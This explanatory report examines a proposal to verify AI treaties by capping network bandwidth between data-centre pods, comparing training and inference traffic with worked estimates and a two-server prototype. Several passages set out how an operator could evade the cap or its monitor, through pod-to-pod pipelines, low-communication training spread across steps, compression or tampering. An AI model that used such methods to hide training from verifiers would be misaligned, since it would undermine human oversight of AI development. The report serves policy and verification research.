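# Separating AI training from inference by limiting data-centre networks

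## What the proposal is and how data-centre networks work

An AI data centre contains thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs and TPUs) and the networks that connect them. Several researchers propose that most data centres keep answering users' requests but lose the fast internal network that developers use to train frontier models, which are the most capable models. Large training runs would then happen only at a few supervised sites.

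The proposal is usually meant for an international agreement, most obviously between the United States and China, under which governments slow or stop the training of more powerful models but keep using the ones they have. Each side needs to check that the other's chips are not being used for prohibited training, but it is hard to tell from outside what a chip is computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that the wiring is attractive to check because the verifier (the party that checks compliance) can inspect cables and switches without seeing the algorithms, model or data of the prover (the party that runs the data centre and has to show that it complies). Checking the wiring only works if training and inference (the everyday running of a finished model) place very different demands on the network.

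### Training and inference

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and fixed rules for combining them with an input. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. Scher and Thiergart base most of their calculations on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 810 GB.

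Pretraining is the stage in which the model learns from a huge body of text. In the forward pass, the accelerators run a batch of text through the model, which predicts each next token. In the backward pass, they work back through the same calculation to find how to change each parameter to improve the predictions. The result, called the gradient, has one correction per parameter, so it is about as large as the model. The optimizer then applies the corrections, and the next batch starts from the updated parameters. For Llama, one round of this process covered about 16 million tokens and took 6.2 seconds.

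Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model generates rollouts, which are answers or sequences of actions, such as attempts at a programming task. A scoring procedure marks them, and an update then makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* points out that much of this work is inference, since generating a rollout uses the model in the same way as answering a customer. Reinforcement learning therefore combines the two kinds of work that the proposal tries to separate.

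During inference, the parameters stay fixed. The accelerators read the prompt and produce the answer one token at a time. They compute no gradient, and one user's answer does not depend on what other copies of the model are doing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) base their argument in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* on this independence. An operator can disconnect one group of inference machines from the others, and that group will still work.

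Training and inference both need more than one chip, partly because of memory. Scher and Thiergart note that Llama at two bytes per parameter does not fit on a server with eight NVIDIA H100 accelerators. Training takes several times more memory than inference, because the machines must hold the whole training state: the parameters, the gradients, and the running averages that the optimizer keeps for every parameter. At sixteen bytes per parameter, a common rule of thumb, Llama's training state takes about 6.5 TB.

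Memory is no longer the main obstacle, though. Based on the figures in NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, the documentation for its GB300 NVL72 rack, the rack's 72 accelerators have about 20.7 TB of fast memory between them, more than enough for Llama's training state. A frontier run has to be spread across a data centre because it would otherwise take too long. Meta did most of Llama's pretraining with groups of 128 accelerators, with each group holding a complete copy of the model, and the batch sizes that Scher and Thiergart report imply that roughly 128 such groups worked together. A run that takes 128 groups two months would take a single group more than twenty years.

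### Splitting a model over many chips

Engineers divide the work of training in several ways, which they usually combine. In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups average their gradients so that all copies stay identical. This exchange is called "all-reduce". In its simplest form, every group sends one model's worth of data and receives the same amount.

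A model passes its input through a series of stages called layers. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer across several accelerators. Each accelerator computes part of the same multiplication, and they must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. They do this many times for every token, so they need the fastest links available.

In pipeline parallelism, different accelerators hold different layers, and each sends its activations, the intermediate results for each token, to the next. In Llama, the activations are 16,384 numbers per token, and in training a gradient of the same size travels back.

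Expert parallelism applies to "mixture-of-experts" models, whose layers contain many separate sub-networks called experts. Each token uses only a few of them. The experts sit on different accelerators, so each token's activations have to travel to the chosen experts and back. This traffic pattern is called "all-to-all" because any accelerator may need to send data to any other.

Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism are as useful for inference as for training, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that they usually involve dozens to the low hundreds of accelerators. Data parallelism is what distinguishes training from inference. A company with a popular model also runs many copies side by side, but copies that only answer questions have no gradients to average. If one draws a boundary around the accelerators that hold a single copy, prompts and answers cross it during inference, while whole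 gradients cross it during ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the gradients need about 1.5 million times the bandwidth.

The proposal makes that imaginary boundary physical by grouping accelerators into pods, with fast links inside each pod and only a slow, limited link to anything outside. A developer could try to get round the limit by running a pipeline from pod to pod, so that activations cross the boundary instead of gradients for the whole model. Activations are still far larger than tokens, so a tight enough limit obstructs this too.

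### The layers of a cluster network

Such a boundary could go around a single rack, such as NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72. The rack contains 18 compute trays, each with four accelerators and two ordinary processors. Another nine trays hold switches for NVLink, NVIDIA's own link between accelerators. NVLink connects each of the 72 accelerators directly to every other over a copper backplane, so for most purposes the rack behaves like one very large chip. Engineers call a set of accelerators joined this way a scale-up domain.

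Between racks runs the backend network. Every accelerator has its own network adapter for it, four to a tray, and the adapters lead through switches to the other racks. The frontend network is separate. It has one adapter per tray, a "data processing unit" with a small computer of its own on board, and it carries prompts, answers, stored data and model files. NVIDIA gives the speeds per accelerator or per tray, and multiplying up gives the rack totals for the backend and frontend:

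| Layer | What it joins | Per accelerator | Per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | The 72 accelerators of one rack | 1,800 GB/s | 130 TB/s |
| Backend network | Racks to one another | 100 GB/s | 7.2 TB/s |
| Frontend network | Racks to storage, the rest of the data centre and the internet | 12.5 GB/s | 0.9 TB/s |

The drop from the first row to the second is smaller than it looks, because the NVLink figure counts traffic in both directions, while makers rate network adapters by traffic in one direction. Measured the same way, the first figure is about nine times the second. The backend figure is eight times the frontend figure.

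Vera Rubin, the successor to the GB300, has the same proportions. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports on its first quarter of sales; its rack again holds 72 accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per accelerator and 200 GB/s for the connection between racks, both double the GB300 figures.

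The frontend adapter also has a 125 MB/s management port for administering the machines remotely. That is very little compared with the rest of the rack's bandwidth, but it is a thousand times the 125 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart suggest, as an illustration, for a pod's entire link to the outside. Anyone enforcing a limit of about that size therefore has to account for the minor cables too.

Network engineers use "east-west traffic" for data moving between machines inside a data centre, such as gradients, and "north-south traffic" for data moving between those machines and the outside world, such as prompts and answers. NVIDIA also counts a rack's exchanges with storage, or with other parts of the same building, as north-south. East-west traffic can travel over the frontend network as well as the backend, since two racks in the same hall can reach each other over either. Removing every backend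 cable therefore removes the best route for east-west traffic but leaves a slower one in place.

NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* argues that inference has its own network requirements: systems that search a body of documents while answering need very fast lookups, and cloud operators have to keep many customers' work from interfering. NVIDIA sells networking equipment, but the point is fair. Lookups in outside storage use the frontend, so removing the backend would not affect them, but a strict limit on the frontend might.

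### Separate sites, missing cables and capped links

One version of the proposal separates training from inference by location. Governments would license a few campuses for large training runs, supervise them closely, and reserve all other data centres for inference. The industry may be moving in this direction anyway. In a report on American infrastructure, Anthropic expected frontier training in 2028 to require five-gigawatt data centres and inference to require a broad network of centres around the country. But if an inference site keeps its full backend network, its operator can still train models there and has only promised not to. Confining large training runs to a few campuses reduces the number of sites that need close supervision, though regulators still need a way to prevent or detect training everywhere else.

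Another version removes the backend network and leaves the racks as they are. An inspector can see that nothing is plugged into the adapters. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* judges that governments could implement this securely with a year's notice, and imagines replacing the fast cables with slow copper connections of about 100 MB/s.

The frontend of a GB300 rack is much faster than that, however, which seems to be the weakness of removing the backend alone. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient of a trillion-parameter model is 2 TB. A rack could send it over the backend in about 0.3 seconds, or over the frontend in 2.2 seconds if the switches beyond the rack kept up. In a training step of about six seconds, like Llama's, the difference would be little more than a nuisance.

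Another version of the proposal therefore caps bandwidth, enforcing a maximum on the data that a pod may send or receive per second. Scher and Thiergart would give each pod a physical switch with a very slow setting for normal operation and a fast one for occasional use, when the operator has to load a new model. A cap can also be combined with removing cables, in which case the operator takes out the backend and a device throttles the frontend. The cap then provides most of the restriction, while removing the backend leaves fewer links to watch. A cap is harder to verify than a missing cable because a throttled cable and an unthrottled one may look the same, so the verifier needs a device it trusts on the line, or at least a trustworthy record of the traffic.

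### Where the idea came from

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, introduced the idea in January 2024 under the name "fixed set", in a report on building governance functions into AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed set as a predefined pod of chips, each authorised to connect only to the others in the pod. A protected hardware component secures the arrangement, and the chips test for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any. The aim is to keep unauthorised buyers from combining many small lots of chips into a training supercomputer.

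O'Gara and colleagues also describe an alternative to fixed sets, the adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with. The cap limits either the number of chips it can exchange data with or its total bandwidth, and a regulator can raise or lower that limit. This would make it easier than with fixed sets to replace failed accelerators, which fail fairly often in large clusters. Both designs are vulnerable under data parallelism, because an attacker who compromised just a few devices could use them to carry averaged gradients between pods.

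Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2024, proposed putting the limit in the networking equipment around the chip instead of in the chip itself. The method can therefore be applied to chips already in use, and they judged it feasible in under two years. But it requires inspectors to enter the data centre at unpredictable times and cameras to watch the cabling between visits. Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge that the limit is as easy to undo as it is to install. Operators can quickly restore the old speeds if large training runs become safe, but so can a government that decides to leave the treaty. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small working prototype on two servers in a project that Scher supervised.

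The same month, the idea appeared in its most ambitious setting so far, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario subtitled "Plan A". The project offers it as a recommendation and explicitly not as a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040, partly by removing the backend network from data centres meant for inference. The chips stay in use. One commenter on the project's announcement preferred to restrict the supply of computing power rather than let data centres multiply, and guessed that the restriction alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

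Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* summarises how the two governments would first track down the existing chips, then move them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites". Each side's auditors may inspect the whitesites in the other's territory. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The other 1.5 per cent would be undeclared compute, meaning accelerators that the verifier does not know about or does not monitor. Limiting the whitesites' networks would not slow training on those chips.

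## How far apart training and inference traffic are

A bandwidth cap has to be above the traffic a pod needs to receive prompts and send answers, and below the traffic it needs to train with other pods at a useful speed. If training needs a million times more traffic than inference, a regulator can set the cap imprecisely and still block training without slowing inference, but if it needs only ten times more, a single improvement in gradient compression could make the cap useless.

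Scher and Thiergart calculate both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 H100s, the size of the groups in which Meta did most of its training. They try to choose assumptions that make training traffic look small and inference traffic look large, so for ordinary training the true gap is probably wider than they calculate.

### Gradients against tokens

Scher and Thiergart assume that data-parallel training exchanges gradients through a "parameter server", a central machine that collects the pods' gradients and sends back the average. Each pod then sends and receives one full gradient per step. Llama's gradient is about 812 GB in their figures, and a step lasts 6.2 seconds, so a pod needs 131 GB/s in each direction. Real clusters more often pass partial sums from machine to machine in a ring, which moves more data per pod but avoids the central bottleneck.

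The 6.2 seconds can be calculated from figures in Meta's paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a standard rule of thumb. With 405 billion parameters and a batch of 16.8 million tokens, that is 4.1 × 10^19 operations. Meta used 16,384 H100s, each performing about 400 trillion operations per second, for a total of 6.6 × 10^18 per second. At that rate, the batch takes 6.2 seconds.

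The same paper shows that two bytes per gradient value was a low estimate for this model. Meta's engineers summed the gradients at four bytes per value to keep the training numerically stable. Scher and Thiergart expected developers to get by with two bytes before long, and at least one has. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its newest models, describes rounding the gradients of the experts, which hold most of the models' parameters, to two bytes before the groups exchange them.

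Inference traffic can be estimated from the size of a token and the number of tokens processed per second. Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits, or a little over two bytes, are enough to identify any of them (2^17 is 131,072). On 16 H100s, Llama reads prompts at about 5,000 tokens per second. A pod of 128 H100s would read 40,000 per second, which comes to 85 KB/s at 17 bits per token. Generating an answer is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, or 17 KB/s for the whole pod. Scher and Thiergart use the higher figure, as if the pod spent nearly all its time reading prompts.

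The least certain step is scaling up from 16 chips to 128, which the paper calls a major source of error because larger pods may get more work out of each chip. The paper checks its estimate against the rate at which a 128-chip pod takes in text during training. Each pod received 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, or 278 KB every 6.2 seconds, which is 45 KB/s. Training needs about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, since the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. A pod that only read prompts, and used its chips equally well, would therefore take in about 135 KB/s. That is less than double the estimate of 85 KB/s, and the difference hardly matters in a comparison with 131 GB/s.

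Training traffic, at 131 GB/s, is about 1.5 million times inference traffic, at 85 KB/s. Under the illustrative cap of 125 KB/s, a single training step would take 75 days instead of six seconds, because sending one gradient would take that long. The cap is set this low to slow down even low-communication training, in which pods exchange compressed updates only rarely. The paper assumes that such methods could cut the traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 MB/s, and the cap is meant to make even that kind of run take about a hundred times longer.

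An operator can also compress tokens. Scher and Thiergart think less than one bit per token is likely, which seems optimistic for prompts that people write. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), Llama 405B scores 0.54 bits per byte at predicting a large, varied collection of text, which is roughly how far the text could be compressed using Llama itself. A token is about four bytes of English, so the limit is a little over two bits per token. Model-generated answers are more predictable than human writing, so the estimate of one bit may hold for them. For prompts, compression would widen the gap between training and inference traffic by a factor of eight or so, but it would require some extra computation on both sides of the boundary.

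### Formulas for other models

The same calculation works for any model:

Training traffic per pod, each way = P × g ÷ T

Inference traffic per pod = G × R × t

Here P is the number of parameters, g the bytes per gradient value, and T the seconds per training step. G is the number of accelerators in the pod, R the tokens each accelerator handles per second, and t the bytes per token.

Developers rarely publish the step time, but one can estimate it as Meta's figures allow for Llama:

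T = 6 × A × B ÷ (N × F)

A is the number of parameters that each token uses, B is the number of tokens in the batch, N is the number of accelerators in the whole run, and F is the number of operations per second that each accelerator achieves. A equals P for Llama but is much smaller than P in a mixture-of-experts model.

There is also a shortcut to the ratio. During one training step, a pod processes some number of tokens, b, and exchanges one gradient. In the same time, an inference pod with the same chips could have read about 3 × b tokens, assuming it does arithmetic at the same rate. The gap is then:

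Ratio ≈ (P × g) ÷ (3 × b × t)

For Llama, b is 131,072 tokens, and the formula gives about 970,000, close to the 1.5 million from measured speeds. The formula does not include chip speed, because faster accelerators speed up training steps and prompt processing by the same proportion. Better hardware therefore raises both kinds of traffic without changing the ratio between them. The cap would have to rise with each generation of chips, but there would be as much room around it as before.

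A larger b, meaning more tokens per pod between exchanges, does narrow the gap. A developer can increase b by using bigger batches, by using fewer and larger pods, or by letting each pod work through many batches between exchanges. The last of these is the main idea of low-communication training.

These effects oppose each other in DeepSeek's largest V4 model. Its sparse design greatly increases the bandwidth that training needs, while its very large batch reduces it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained with batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. At two bytes per value, the gradient is 3.2 TB, four times Llama's, but each token needs only about an eighth of the arithmetic. On a cluster as fast as Llama's, a step would take 4.2 seconds, and every pod would need about 760 GB/s each way. If 64 pods shared the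 largest batch, each would process about 1.5 million tokens per step, and the shortcut would give a ratio of about 340,000. That is still very large, though only a third of the ratio the same formula gives for Llama.

### DeepSeek-R1 and faster inference

Sarbakysh and Moskvin make a rougher estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradient is about 1.34 TB at two bytes per value. They assume a 10-second step, which gives 134 GB/s in each direction, and round the total to the order of 100 GB/s. The step time is a guess, but it seems reasonable when compared with the training of V3, which has the same architecture as R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek trained V3 on a trillion tokens every 3.7 days with 2,048 accelerators. That is about 3.1 million tokens per second, so a 10-second step would mean a batch of 31 million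 tokens, which is between the batch sizes of Llama and V4.

The inference estimate assumes on the order of 10,000 tokens per second per accelerator, 72 accelerators in a pod and two bytes per token. This gives 1.4 MB/s, rounded to 1 MB/s. The ratio of training to inference traffic is therefore around 100,000, compared with 1.5 million for Llama.

The drop comes almost entirely from the inference side. R1 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, about an eleventh as many as Llama. The 10,000 figure also comes from newer chips, but the assumed training step fits the older chips on which DeepSeek trained V3. This mismatch makes the gap look smaller than it is, because a developer who trained on 2026 racks would finish each step sooner and need more bandwidth for the gradients.

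Other measurements suggest that the 10,000 figure is about right for a busy machine. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured about 12,500 tokens per second per chip on a GB300 rack running R1 when each user received 93 tokens per second. At 231 tokens per second per user, the chip's total fell to about 1,100. An operator who promises very fast answers therefore sends less data in total.

Racks that only read prompts produce the most traffic. *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), a post by LMSYS, a group that develops open-source serving software, reports 26,156 tokens per second per chip for this work. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists benchmark results for whole racks, including a preview entry for Vera Rubin. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives figures for DeepSeek's own live service on H800s,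 which are older chips. DeepSeek reads prompts on groups of 32 chips and generates answers on separate groups of 144.

At 17 bits per token, these speeds translate into the following traffic:

| Pod and task | Source of the speed | Tokens per second | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 H100s, Llama 405B, reading prompts | Scher and Thiergart | 40,000 | 85 KB/s |
| 144 H800s, DeepSeek V3 and R1, generating answers | *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* | 266,000 | 570 KB/s |
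| 32 H800s, DeepSeek V3 and R1, reading prompts | *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* | 295,000 | 630 KB/s |
| 72 GB300s, DeepSeek-R1, benchmark | NVIDIA | 676,000 | 1.4 MB/s |
| 72 Vera Rubin chips, DeepSeek-R1, benchmark | NVIDIA | 1,183,000 | 2.5 MB/s |
| 72 GB200s, DeepSeek V3 and R1, reading prompts | LMSYS | 1,883,000 | 4.0 MB/s |

A cap of 125 KB/s would be enough for the first row but too low for every other row. The racks in the last three rows need 11 to 32 times as much, unless the operator compresses the tokens. The cap was only an illustration for Llama on H100s, but the table shows how quickly a fixed number would go out of date. A treaty would do better to set a formula or tie the cap to the type of chip in the pod.

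### Activations across the boundary

Exchanging whole gradients is the most wasteful way to train across a slow link. A pipeline that runs from pod to pod sends only activations and their gradients, and Scher and Thiergart compare this traffic with the tokens themselves:

Ratio = (activation width × bits per activation × 2) ÷ bits per token

The 2 stands for the forward and backward passes. Llama's activations are 16,384 numbers wide at 16 bits each, and a token takes 17 bits, so the ratio is about 31,000. Scher and Thiergart claim only "at least 1,000x", which leaves a factor of about 30 to allow for narrower models and compressed activations. 1,000 seems the sensible figure to plan with. With either figure, most of the margin from the gradient calculation is gone.

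Designers choose a model's width for reasons unrelated to bandwidth caps. V4's largest model is 7,168 wide, which on its own would bring the ratio down to about 13,500. But according to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model also has unusual connections between layers, with an expansion factor of four, which increase the traffic between pipeline stages. If traffic grew by the full factor of four, the ratio would be about 54,000. A developer designing a model specifically to stay under a cap would instead make the activations as narrow as possible.

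Scher and Thiergart consider an operator who declares 128 pods of 128 H100s as inference pods, each capped at 125 KB/s in each direction, and secretly chains them into one pipeline to train a model 128 times deeper than Llama. They let the operator use activations only 5,000 numbers wide, so each token takes 10,000 bytes and the cap allows 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression and other tricks improved this a hundredfold, the pipeline would handle only 1,250 tokens per second, while Meta trained Llama at 2.6 million. They conclude that training would be about 2,000 times slower.

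That comparison overstates the cap's effect, because it mixes the effects of the network and the model's size. A model 128 times deeper than Llama needs about 128 times as much arithmetic per token, so the same 16,384 chips could train it at only about 20,000 tokens per second on a perfect network. The slowdown factor (how many times longer a run takes on the same chips with the limits than without them) is therefore about 16 with the hundredfold improvement, and 1,600 without it.

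This run would still be no threat, because the model would have some 52 trillion parameters, and at 20,000 tokens per second, training it on even one token per parameter would take about 80 years. For a model of Llama's own size spread across the same pods, the factor of 2,000 is about right. But the example shows that developers can weaken the cap's effect by adding parameters without widening the model, because pipeline traffic depends on a model's width while the time spent on arithmetic depends on its total size. Scher and Thiergart make the related point that width grows more slowly than parameter count as models get larger.

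Scher and Thiergart cite work on "SWARM parallelism", a variant of pipeline parallelism for poorly connected machines, in which researchers trained models with a billion parameters over links of 62.5 MB/s and still used their accelerators efficiently. Those models are far too small to concern treaty negotiators, but the result suggests that a cap of tens of megabytes per second would be too loose. An operator might also use very small batches to make the traffic look like ordinary inference.

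Expert parallelism is much less useful to a violator. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, keeping the experts busy takes 1 GB/s of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. A single chip working at Llama's 400 trillion would need about 65 GB/s, half of what a whole Llama pod needs for its gradients. Even on a fast network, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes limiting this traffic by sending each token to at most four servers, and scheduling the work so that chips computed while the data travelled. Nobody would choose to run this across a slow boundary, for training or for inference, so an inference pod has to be large enough to hold all the experts.

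### The two-server experiment

Until July 2026, the evidence for the gap came largely from calculations like these. Sarbakysh and Moskvin then ran training and inference on real accelerators and measured the traffic. They rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two 80 GB A100 accelerators. An ordinary Ethernet link of 12.5 GB/s connected the servers. Inside each server, the accelerators communicated at about 32 GB/s, roughly a twentieth of the speed NVLink would have provided.

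For training, they continued the training of two existing models across both servers. One was Llama 3.1 8B, a small relative of the 405B model, which they ran for 400 steps on a public collection of web text. The other was a small mixture-of-experts model from the Mixtral family, with 3.7 billion parameters. For inference they used three models:

- Llama 2 70B, which answered written instructions in up to 1,024 tokens
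- Stable Diffusion XL, which drew images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from short captions
- Wan2.2, which made video clips of about five seconds, also from captions

A small program on each server read the network counters and sent them to a database every 15 seconds. It recorded the bytes and packets passing between the servers, the bytes moving inside each server, and a running total. The graphs show five-minute averages. After looking at the results, the two researchers set one alarm at 1 MB/s and a second for more than 2 GB crossing in an hour. The hourly limit is stricter for steady traffic, since it equals about 560 KB/s.

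Both training runs produced between 2 and 3 GB/s of traffic between the servers, although the caption of one graph gives about 1 GB/s. Text inference averaged about 10 KB/s, so training produced between 100,000 and 300,000 times as much traffic. This is in line with the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, but the agreement is partly luck, because the models and clusters were hundreds of times smaller than those used for frontier AI.

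The training software also generated somewhat more traffic than necessary. It spread the parameters over all four accelerators, so the servers had to exchange parameters as well as gradients at every step. The training state of an eight-billion-parameter model takes about 128 GB, which would have fitted in one server's 160 GB of memory. An operator trying to save bandwidth would have kept a full copy of the training state in each server and exchanged only the gradients.

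Sarbakysh and Moskvin judge that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would stop such a run from finishing in a reasonable time, and the arithmetic supports them. One gradient for the 8B model is 16 GB, which would take about four and a half hours to send, so the 400 steps would take 74 days.

The report describes its inference test in two ways. The caption of the main graph calls it "distributed inference" on two servers, but the description of the workloads has Llama 2 70B running on a single server. The single-server description is almost certainly right. The model takes 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it just fits on one server, and the measured traffic is far too low for a model split across two. In one test the load was half a query per second with answers of about 500 words, or some 330 tokens per second. Llama 2 70B has activations 8,192 numbers wide, so a pipeline across the two servers would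 have carried more than 5 MB/s, which is five hundred times the measured traffic and well over the report's threshold.

The experiment compared training across a boundary with inference that, at least for text, stayed on one side of it. This represents the proposal fairly as long as every pod holds a complete copy of the model, as the proposal intends. It doesn't show that inference needs little bandwidth wherever the boundary is drawn. If an inspector drew the boundary through the middle of a model, legitimate inference would set off the alarm.

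Images came much closer to the limit. At the same half a query per second, traffic peaked at about 700 KB/s. The report's caption places this "roughly an order of magnitude" below training, which understates the gap, since 2 GB/s is nearly 3,000 times as much. The low query rate should worry a regulator. The peak suggests about 1.4 MB per image. NVIDIA lists a single B200, a recent accelerator, as producing about two Stable Diffusion XL images per second, so 72 of them would produce about 150 and need some 200 MB/s to deliver them. A more compact file format would reduce this several times over, but not to 1 MB/s, so a rack that serves images all day could not work under a cap meant for text.

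Generating video was less of a problem because it takes much more computation per byte. In the experiment, the network was quiet for long stretches between bursts of video traffic. NVIDIA's benchmark results support this, since a whole GB300 rack produced only about two clips every three seconds.

In their last test, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried to evade their own alarm. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, a low-communication method, so the two servers each worked alone for 500 steps before exchanging updates. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Instead of a steady stream, there were occasional bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s with no traffic in between, and the bursts easily set off the alarm.

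The bursts look slow because their speed is averaged over five minutes. In that time, 150 to 200 MB/s adds up to 45 to 60 GB, about what one exchange should take for this model at four bytes per value, counting both directions. The servers could have sent that much in a few seconds at full speed. The volume also suggests that the whole test contained only about two exchanges, which is very little evidence of how such a run behaves over weeks.

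The attack in the test was also simple. A real violator would spread each exchange over the 500 steps that follow instead of sending everything in one burst. If the two runs took about equally long, that would have meant a steady 20 MB/s or so. The alarm would still have caught it, but with a twentyfold margin instead of a two-hundredfold one. The violator could also compress the updates, since the test did not use compression, or tamper with the monitor, which was only a program on the operator's own machines.

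The slow hardware probably matters less. Faster accelerators with NVLink would finish each training step sooner and need more bandwidth between servers, so a repeat on modern racks should show more training traffic. The traffic from production inference is more uncertain. DeepSeek's groups of 32 and 144 chips span many servers, and the chips in each group constantly exchange activations. The company also reads a prompt in one group and writes the answer in another, so it must send the intermediate results for the whole prompt between them. Those results are much larger than the tokens, and the experiment included no similar transfer.

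## How an inference-only data centre would be wired

In the two-server experiment, the boundary ran between two machines. The designers of a real inference data centre have to choose where to put it. The simplest place would be the edge of the site, because nothing would need rewiring.

### Sites joined by fibre

That would not work, because separate sites can train together. The research group Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, worked out how to spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 American sites, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. The run would use about 51,000 GB200 racks, the generation before the GB300, to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. The sites would use data parallelism and average their gradients over 4,800 km of fibre.

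The timing is tight but feasible. A batch of 1.1 billion tokens takes about 4.8 seconds to process, and Epoch AI wanted the exchange of gradients to add no more than 5 per cent, or about a quarter of a second. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the fibre. The gradient is 144 TB at two bytes per value, so with links of 750 TB/s between neighbouring sites, the exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost only about $410 million ($290 million for the fibre and $120 million for the switches), compared with about $90 billion to build the data centres, excluding the chips.

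Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer single campuses wherever they could get enough power, because long links can fail, complicate the software and need permits from several states. But some of the largest companies already train across sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre, according to its report *Gemini 2.5*. Epoch AI describes the buildings as close together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, but OpenAI and Google have not published how far apart the sites were. NVIDIA has tested training across 1,000 km with a 340-billion-parameter model.

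Microsoft has built a permanent network for this purpose. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fibre because the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the sites roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes the whole network of sites as supporting one training job.

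Cloud customers can now buy similar connections. Google offers a network that can join more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster, according to *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026). *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that WhiteFiber, a much smaller cloud company, sells two data centres 83 km apart as a single cluster. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an announcement by the storage supplier, WEKA, gives the link's speed as 17 TB/s. At that speed, the link could carry the 2 TB gradient of a trillion-parameter model in about an eighth of a second.

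Capping only the fibre that leaves each site would not be enough, because a large site can train a model without outside help and its legitimate traffic requires a high cap. Epoch AI's smallest site would hold about 1,530 racks. If each rack needed 4 MB/s, as GB200 racks did when LMSYS measured them processing prompts, the site's cap would have to be at least 6 GB/s, and the site could send a 2 TB gradient in under six minutes. A single rack capped at 4 MB/s would need almost six days. Inference traffic grows with the number of accelerators that share a link, but the gradient stays the same size, so many small pods with separate caps restrict training far more than one large pod.

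### What removing the backend leaves

The limit therefore has to apply inside the building. Removing only the backend network is not enough, because racks could still exchange gradients over the frontend network in a few seconds.

The frontend is also getting faster. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists 100 GB/s of frontend bandwidth per tray for Vera Rubin, or 1.8 TB/s per rack, twice the GB300 figure. The GB200 racks in Epoch AI's example, which are two generations older, each have 3.6 TB/s of backend bandwidth for training. A Vera Rubin rack with its backend disconnected would still have half that bandwidth through its frontend.

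Removing the backend network makes a cap easier to enforce because a verifier would have fewer fast adapters to watch. Based on NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a parts list for GB300 clusters, the number would fall from 90 per rack to 18.

### Choosing the size of a pod

A pod should be large enough to serve the largest permitted model but too small to train a larger one. This is possible because the training state takes up about eight bytes per parameter even with the most memory-efficient methods, while serving can take about one.

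In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology, makes each GB200 rack a pod. Each rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory. A model with six trillion parameters, Lucid's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable, takes up 6 TB and leaves the rest for users' conversations. Training a model ten times that size would take 480 TB, or 36 racks, at eight bytes per parameter, and 71 racks at the usual sixteen. A violator would have to split each copy of the model over dozens of pods, and every token would cross the capped links between them many times.

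The protection is weaker for smaller models. At eight bytes per parameter, the same rack can hold the training state of a model with 1.7 trillion parameters. If the operator stores some of the training state in the slower memory attached to the rack's CPUs, the total memory available is 30.5 TB and the limit rises to 3.8 trillion parameters. Such a run would not need to send gradients out of the pod, but it would be slow because one rack would have to do all the work.

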